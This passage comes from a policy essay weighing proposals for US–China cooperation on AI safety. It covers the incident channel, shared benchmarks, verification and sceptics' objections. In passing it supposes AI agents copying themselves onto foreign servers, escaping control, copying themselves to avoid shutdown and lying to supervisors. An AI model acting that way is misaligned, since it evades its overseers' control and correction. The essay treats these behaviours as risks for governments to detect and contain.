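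Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session of the AI Dialogue in Shenzhen. Five days later, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next session as planned for November.

### How the agreements compare with Wong's lists

| Wong's proposal | Closest official step | Main difference |
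|---|---|---|
| Joint committee of officials and outside experts | AI Dialogue | Senior economic officials led the first round |
| Shared danger signs and benchmarks | US plan to exchange testing practices | No common tests yet |
| Safe channel for red flags | Incident channel | Links governments, not scientists |
| Joint tracking of malicious agents | None announced | |
| Limits on training data | None announced | |
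| Open research and a renewed science pact | Five-year extension of the pact | Excludes critical and emerging technologies |

The overlap is not evidence that Wong influenced either government. Knight and Singer published similar ideas two months before Wong's June essay, and talks, hotlines and shared safety practices are familiar from the Cold War. The official agreements also include the reported pledge on military decisions, which is on neither of Wong's lists.

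The incident channel comes closest to a working safeguard. It could help if hackers tried to stoke a conflict, as Wong fears. If a power grid failed, for example, officials could ask the other side whether it was responsible before retaliating. A government could also use the channel to warn that one of its country's models had escaped control. This use is less certain, because the warning would be embarrassing and might reveal what the model can do.

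Nobody outside the two governments seems to know when they would use the channel. When the White House announced it, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

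These details could decide whether the channel works. For example, an American model might copy itself onto a server in another country during a test, and its developer might delete the copy an hour later, with nobody hurt. If Washington doesn't have to report this, Beijing may learn about such behaviour only when it does real damage. If Washington must report such incidents, the channel might carry so many minor alerts that officials stop paying attention. Wong's shared benchmarks could help by giving both sides a common scale for how serious an incident is.

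Some people on the Chinese side apparently see the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue discuss in November?"), from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do about a country that fails to report. Agreeing on definitions would be a step towards Wong's list of danger signs, but the two countries would still be a long way from having a test that both run.

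On the American side, Bessent has also talked about testing. In a speech on November 10, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is closer to Knight and Singer's exchange of methods than to Wong's exchange of findings. Abiri wants to go further and make the next topic what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Trump may not agree, since he was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same article.

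The arrangement also depends heavily on trade relations. Knight and Singer wanted a narrow conversation about AI risk that could survive changes in the wider relationship. Instead, the AI talks began inside the trade negotiations, under the same two officials. The talks therefore have powerful sponsors, but a tariff dispute could interrupt them. In September, the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months, and its future is on the agenda when Trump and Xi meet again in Miami in mid-December.

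## What do sceptics say, and can Wong's case answer them?

No critic seems to have answered Wong by name, and the book with Babic doesn't appear to have a published review. But many people reject Wong's position or accept only a small part of it. They doubt that the two governments fear the same thing, that a deal would be safer than an American lead, that anyone could check whether promises were kept, and that rivals can work on safety together without giving away dangerous knowledge.

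### Do the two governments fear the same thing?

President Trump has dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity and seems worried instead about losing to China. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, he was still arguing that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

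Official Chinese statements about AI have become more alarmed. A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects other Chinese statements, including one that AI could replace humankind and cause its extinction in the long term. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging quotations. A warning in a party journal doesn't prove that Beijing would restrain its own companies.

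If Trump means what he says, Wong's case has a serious problem, because mutual restraint fails when even one government thinks the danger is small. But some of Trump's officials take the danger more seriously. *Ahead of Beijing*, the Institute for Security and Technology's account of an April 2026 trip to discuss loss of control with Chinese experts, cites a newspaper profile of Treasury Secretary Bessent. The profile described a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. Trump himself agreed to the incident channel, and a government can want warning of a rogue AI agent without believing that one could kill everybody.

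Dong Ting of Tsinghua University has a deeper objection. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong argues that even survival can't unite humanity because countries and companies compete to define the risk. When Americans stress existential risk from the most advanced models, they cast Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. When China calls AI safety a "global public good", it challenges Western dominance. Companies choose safety benchmarks that favour their own approach. Dong concludes that a unified framework for governing AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary", and would rather let countries try different systems and learn from each other.

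Wong would probably accept much of this. Wong said on Policy Prompt, when discussing middle powers, that countries can align on particular issues without being united. Wong added that a declaration signed by almost 200 countries might be good publicity but wouldn't bring real safety. Wong's proposed joint list of danger signs needs only a little agreement. An American who fears superintelligence and a Chinese official who fears social disorder could both want to know whether an AI agent copies itself to avoid being shut down.

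A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua's centre for international security, suggests that the official talks start with three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Both governments could find their own concerns among these.

Dong's remark about benchmarks is harder for Wong to answer. Whoever chooses the tests influences whose models look dangerous. A test of how easily outsiders can remove a model's safeguards would tend to embarrass developers who let anyone download their models, as many Chinese companies do. A test of what the most powerful models can do on their own would probably embarrass American companies. A joint committee could include both tests, but its members would be bargaining as well as measuring, and Wong treats the job as mainly scientific.

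### Would an American lead be safer?

The historian Hal Brands calls US advantage "the bedrock of stability" in the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Alnajar quotes the phrase in a review of a volume Brands edited on AI and geopolitics. The AI company Anthropic takes a similar view in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. It says democracies must lead, already have far more computing power, and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

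A lead can be useful even to someone whose main fear is extinction. If American laboratories were a year ahead, they could spend six months testing a dangerous system and still finish first, which they couldn't do with a lead of three weeks. But the lead makes the world safer only if they use the time for caution, and a president who thinks the leading nation "wins" may prefer to use it to get further ahead.

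Brands's own contributors give reasons for doubt. Mark Leonard expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase the advantage of moving first. As Alnajar points out, Brands also accepts that first movers are eventually overtaken, but he applies this only to America's rivals. Another contributor, Jacquelyn Schneider, draws on experiments and war games to argue that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to make a country strike first. This is a problem for Brands, because a country with a big lead seems more likely to be overconfident, and for Babic and Wong, because calming exaggerated fears might prevent fewer wars than they hope.

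The United States tries to keep its lead mainly through export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools that make them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in November amid new friction over the chip restrictions. Two weeks later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said Washington could choose between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls, but would most likely settle on something in between.

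Bessent sees no contradiction between competing and talking. In his November 10 speech, he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he also defended the AI Dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. This position is closer to Wong's than Bessent's attack on Sanders's panel in the spring might suggest.

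Babic and Wong reply briefly to people who oppose selling chips to China. They say the critics ignore the benefits to middle-class American households, which get better access to leading electronics at lower prices, and the leverage the United States gains when the world depends on its technology.

The point about households doesn't fit the chips in dispute, because the H200 is a processor for data centres, and selling more H200s to China could leave fewer for American buyers. The point about leverage is better, because if Chinese companies rely on Nvidia, Beijing has something to lose if relations collapse, and Washington could ask for safety measures in return for a steady supply. But this works only if Washington is prepared to cut off the supply, which means threatening export controls again. The leverage would also shrink as China learned to make better chips itself.

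Neither point answers the security worry that China's armed forces might use the chips, or that a Chinese laboratory might use them to build a dangerous system sooner. Babic and Wong quote the historian Chris Miller's claim that the controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking, and they don't dispute it. Someone who fears misaligned AI from any country might welcome that delay.

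Other critics of the controls say more about security. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review by a participant in international safety talks, argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That's only partly reassuring, since civilian models can also have military uses. The essay also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where American companies get their best chips, if it believed those companies were close to AGI. This danger would exist even if Beijing were wrong about their progress.

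The same essay argues that the controls block progress on international AI safety. This claim has held up less well, because the two governments set up the AI Dialogue in September 2026 while chip restrictions were still in force. The controls may still make talks more bitter.

### Where does Dario Amodei stand?

In January 2026, Babic and Wong criticised Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for emphasising safety at home while encouraging talk of an arms race abroad. Amodei's position is now harder to classify. In September, he published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. But he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

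Amodei still wants China to be part of any worldwide slowdown. ABC News quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He therefore agrees with Wong that the United States can't solve the problem alone, but he wants to keep China behind while the two countries cooperate. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering and confrontation, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

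The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. This supports Wong's view that both sides have to gain something. But Salib also thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, which is very different from the bridge-building that Babic and Wong recommend.

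### Could anyone check a promise?

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, supports talks with China but explains better than most sceptics why they might achieve little. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) notes that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but counting algorithms is much harder, and finding out everything an algorithm can do is harder still. Private companies build most American AI, so the government would be making promises about those companies' work.

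Progress could also be very slow. Sullivan says the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, although few reasonable people would disagree with it. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. If a deal about a particular AI model took as long, developers would probably have replaced the model before anyone signed.

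Wong offers no method of verification. A joint committee could test every model developers handed over and never learn about another one in a military laboratory. However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check how much computing power a developer used to train a model, or whether the developer trained it on a particular set of data. These methods are at an early stage, and some would need tamper-resistant hardware.

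Bucknall and colleagues think verification is one of the better subjects for rivals to research together, because each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped to design. The two sides can also limit what inspectors learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A country might still try to hide a backdoor in a jointly designed tool to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

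Verification doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that China is keeping a promise to hold back, and inspectors look for a secret training run and find nothing. If they had a 40% chance of finding a run that existed and never raise false alarms, the probability that China is keeping its promise rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5%. That's just short of the two-thirds that the United States needed in the earlier example with a 20% risk of catastrophe. With an 80% chance of finding a secret run, the probability would rise to 83%, which is enough.

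In that example, inspections that catch more than half of cheating would make restraint worthwhile. If American leaders feared defeat so much that they needed to be seven-eighths sure China was complying, inspectors would have to catch about 86%. Fairly crude checks could therefore help two governments that fear AI more than they fear each other, but wouldn't do much for two that mainly fear being beaten.

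Sceptics also suspect that a government might use talks to gain time. This works best against a rival that has agreed to wait, and neither the AI Dialogue nor Wong's proposals involve a pause. Empty publicity is a more realistic danger, because leaders can announce a channel and then never use it. Even so, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that Trump and Xi didn't need a formal agreement, and that acknowledging a risk to both countries would create "political space". That may be true, but officials would then have to use that space. Even by Sullivan's sympathetic account, the 2024 Geneva talks produced no significant results, although the two sides identified areas for further work.

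### Would joint safety work spread dangerous abilities?

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to get the best performance they can out of it. The techniques they use can also make a rival's model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their systems. A rival that wants its model to have a dangerous ability can also use test scores to check whether the latest version is getting closer.

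Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation in four areas of safety work would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation, though they don't rule out cooperation on any of them.

| Area | Example | A risk of cooperating |
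|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking the computing power used in training | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries bend the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build something harmful |
| Evaluation | Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Testing techniques improve a rival's model |

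Babic pointed out on Policy Prompt that the mathematics behind AI is public, which suggests that countries might give little away by sharing tests. But someone who knows the mathematics may still not know how to get the most out of a particular model. The American government clearly thinks there is something to protect, as it has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems.

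Wong's case has better support from history. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Both countries benefited if neither set off a weapon by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A reliable way to stop an AI agent from copying itself might be worth sharing for the same reason, as long as it didn't also reveal how to build a better agent.

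This objection affects some of Wong's proposals more than others. Tests of an agent's abilities, such as how well it can break into a foreign server, are much more sensitive than tests of its tendencies. Knowing whether an agent lies to its supervisors, for example, would be of limited use to someone building a weapon. Wong asks for "capability benchmarks" and includes hazardous autonomy, which could involve both kinds of test. The channel for red flags is riskier still, because it would carry models' actual weaknesses.

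Wong could meet much of the objection by changing the order of the committee's work. The committee could begin by defining an AI incident, which the incident channel needs anyway, and by testing what models tend to do. It could leave tests of dangerous abilities until the two sides had some experience of working together.

### Cooperation without trust

Several writers who accept much of the sceptics' case still want the two countries to cooperate. Sullivan says he worked hard in government to keep the American lead, and thinks intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary. His reasons, which overlap with Wong's, are that terrorists could use AI against both countries, military AI could start a war by accident, and a powerful misaligned system could do grave harm to humanity.

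Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du go further in separating cooperation from trust. In an article republished by the University of Technology Sydney as *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), they say that the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma, a diagnosis Babic and Wong reject. Yet they argue that the United States has a security interest in working with China on AI safety, and that it can do so without trusting China, sharing its most advanced models or slowing down. Both countries would benefit from containing an AI-enabled cyberattack before it spread through shared software and supply chains.

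MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose the narrowest version in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the two sides to exchange technical good practice without negotiating anything, and to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the discussions. Like Wong, they want technical experts to take part, but as members of official delegations led by senior officials. Sullivan also values unofficial talks but thinks nothing can replace direct contact between governments, so Wong's mixed committee would need an official channel alongside it.

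These arguments support Wong's central claim that rivals can cooperate out of self-interest. Wong can also justify a warning line or an exchange of testing methods without winning the argument about the stag hunt. But Wong asks for more. Babic and Wong say cooperation requires trust and transparency, and they want international institutions that can settle disputes. The channel for red flags Wong proposed in June would also depend on trust.

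Narrow cooperation can do without trust because neither country has to slow its AI development. A warning line might help the two countries contain an AI agent that has already escaped, and better tests might reveal that a new model is dangerous, but neither gives a laboratory much reason to stop when its rival is a month behind. That may be acceptable if the main danger is a cyberattack or an accident that officials can bring under control. But if the danger is human extinction, developers may have to stop building a system they think would put them ahead, and they are unlikely to stop without some assurance that their rivals will too.
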